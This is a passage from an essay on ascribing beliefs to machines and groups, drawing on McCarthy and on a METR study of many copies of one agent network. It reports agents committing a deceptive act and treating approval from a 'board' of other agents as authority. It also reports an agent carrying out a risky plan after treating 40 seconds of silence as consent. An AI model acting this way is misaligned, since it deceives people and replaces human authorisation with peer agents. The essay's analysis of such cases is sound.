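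That model accounted for about 95 per cent of the participants. Similar motives in copies of one network may reflect a single disposition that they all share, whereas similar motives in 700 people would be 700 fairly separate pieces of evidence. If the copies do share a disposition, part of what METR found is best ascribed to the network. The disposition could have come from training, since METR mentions a researcher's remark that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents in certain cases, but METR did not investigate this.

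The agents also gave themselves names and used them to address one another. METR found that each name usually referred to the same agent throughout. This is close to the puzzle that Lederman and Mahowald raised, since no human had used those names for those agents. A sceptic could answer that many of the names were adapted from task labels that people had written, but that does not explain how a name came to refer to one agent and not another with the same task.

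### Programs that ascribe beliefs

METR used AI agents to compile its table of motives, so machines were ascribing mental states to other machines. Its investigators had six days and over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and could not have read them all. They found that the agents doing the analysis often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One analysing agent didn't make clear that an act it described was deceptive. METR asked a second agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have made the act sound too worrying, because the agent that committed it had obtained the board's approval. The second agent thus treated the approval as meaningful, although the board consisted only of other agents with no authority to approve anything.

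McCarthy expected that programs would have to make such ascriptions. His trip-planning program must treat travel agents and reservation computers as knowing things, and he thought it might also have to ascribe a passive form of knowledge to books. He argued that the better such a program is at interpreting what it is told, the less it needs to know about how its informant stores the information, and the more its ascriptions will look like the ones people make about each other.

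McCarthy also asked when we can legitimately say that a machine knows a user wants to book a trip to Boston and is able to make the booking, but refuses. A planner's response should depend on which parts of this are true. If the machine does not know what the user wants, the planner should tell it. If the machine cannot provide a seat, the planner should look for another flight. If it can provide one but refuses, the planner might turn to a human clerk.

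A planner that deals with Max also has to choose the right bearer for a belief. Suppose it learns that Max told one passenger the 8.15 was late. If the information came from the company's timetable, the planner can ascribe the belief to the product and expect the same answer in any new conversation. If the passenger supplied it, the planner should ascribe the belief to that thread alone. A planner that recorded only "Max believes the 8.15 is late" would sometimes send people to the platform at the wrong time.

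Groups are harder because the planner must distinguish what a group accepts from what its members think. The agents in the July incident did this inconsistently. One that wanted to contact an outsider first asked its team to consent or veto. Another announced a risky plan, waited about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. It treated the group as having consented, although perhaps no member had read the message. These single episodes do not show how often such errors occur.

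The committee with three members would be a more direct test. We could tell a language model how each member voted on two questions, whether the other country wants to keep the treaty and whether it is able to, and that the committee adopts the majority answer to each question and infers the rest. The model should answer that the committee believes the other country both wants to keep the treaty and is able to, although only Member 1 believes both. If we then say that the committee votes directly on the combined claim, the model should change its answer about the committee but not its answers about the members. In a harder version, we would omit the rule, and the right response would be to ask how the committee reaches its decisions.
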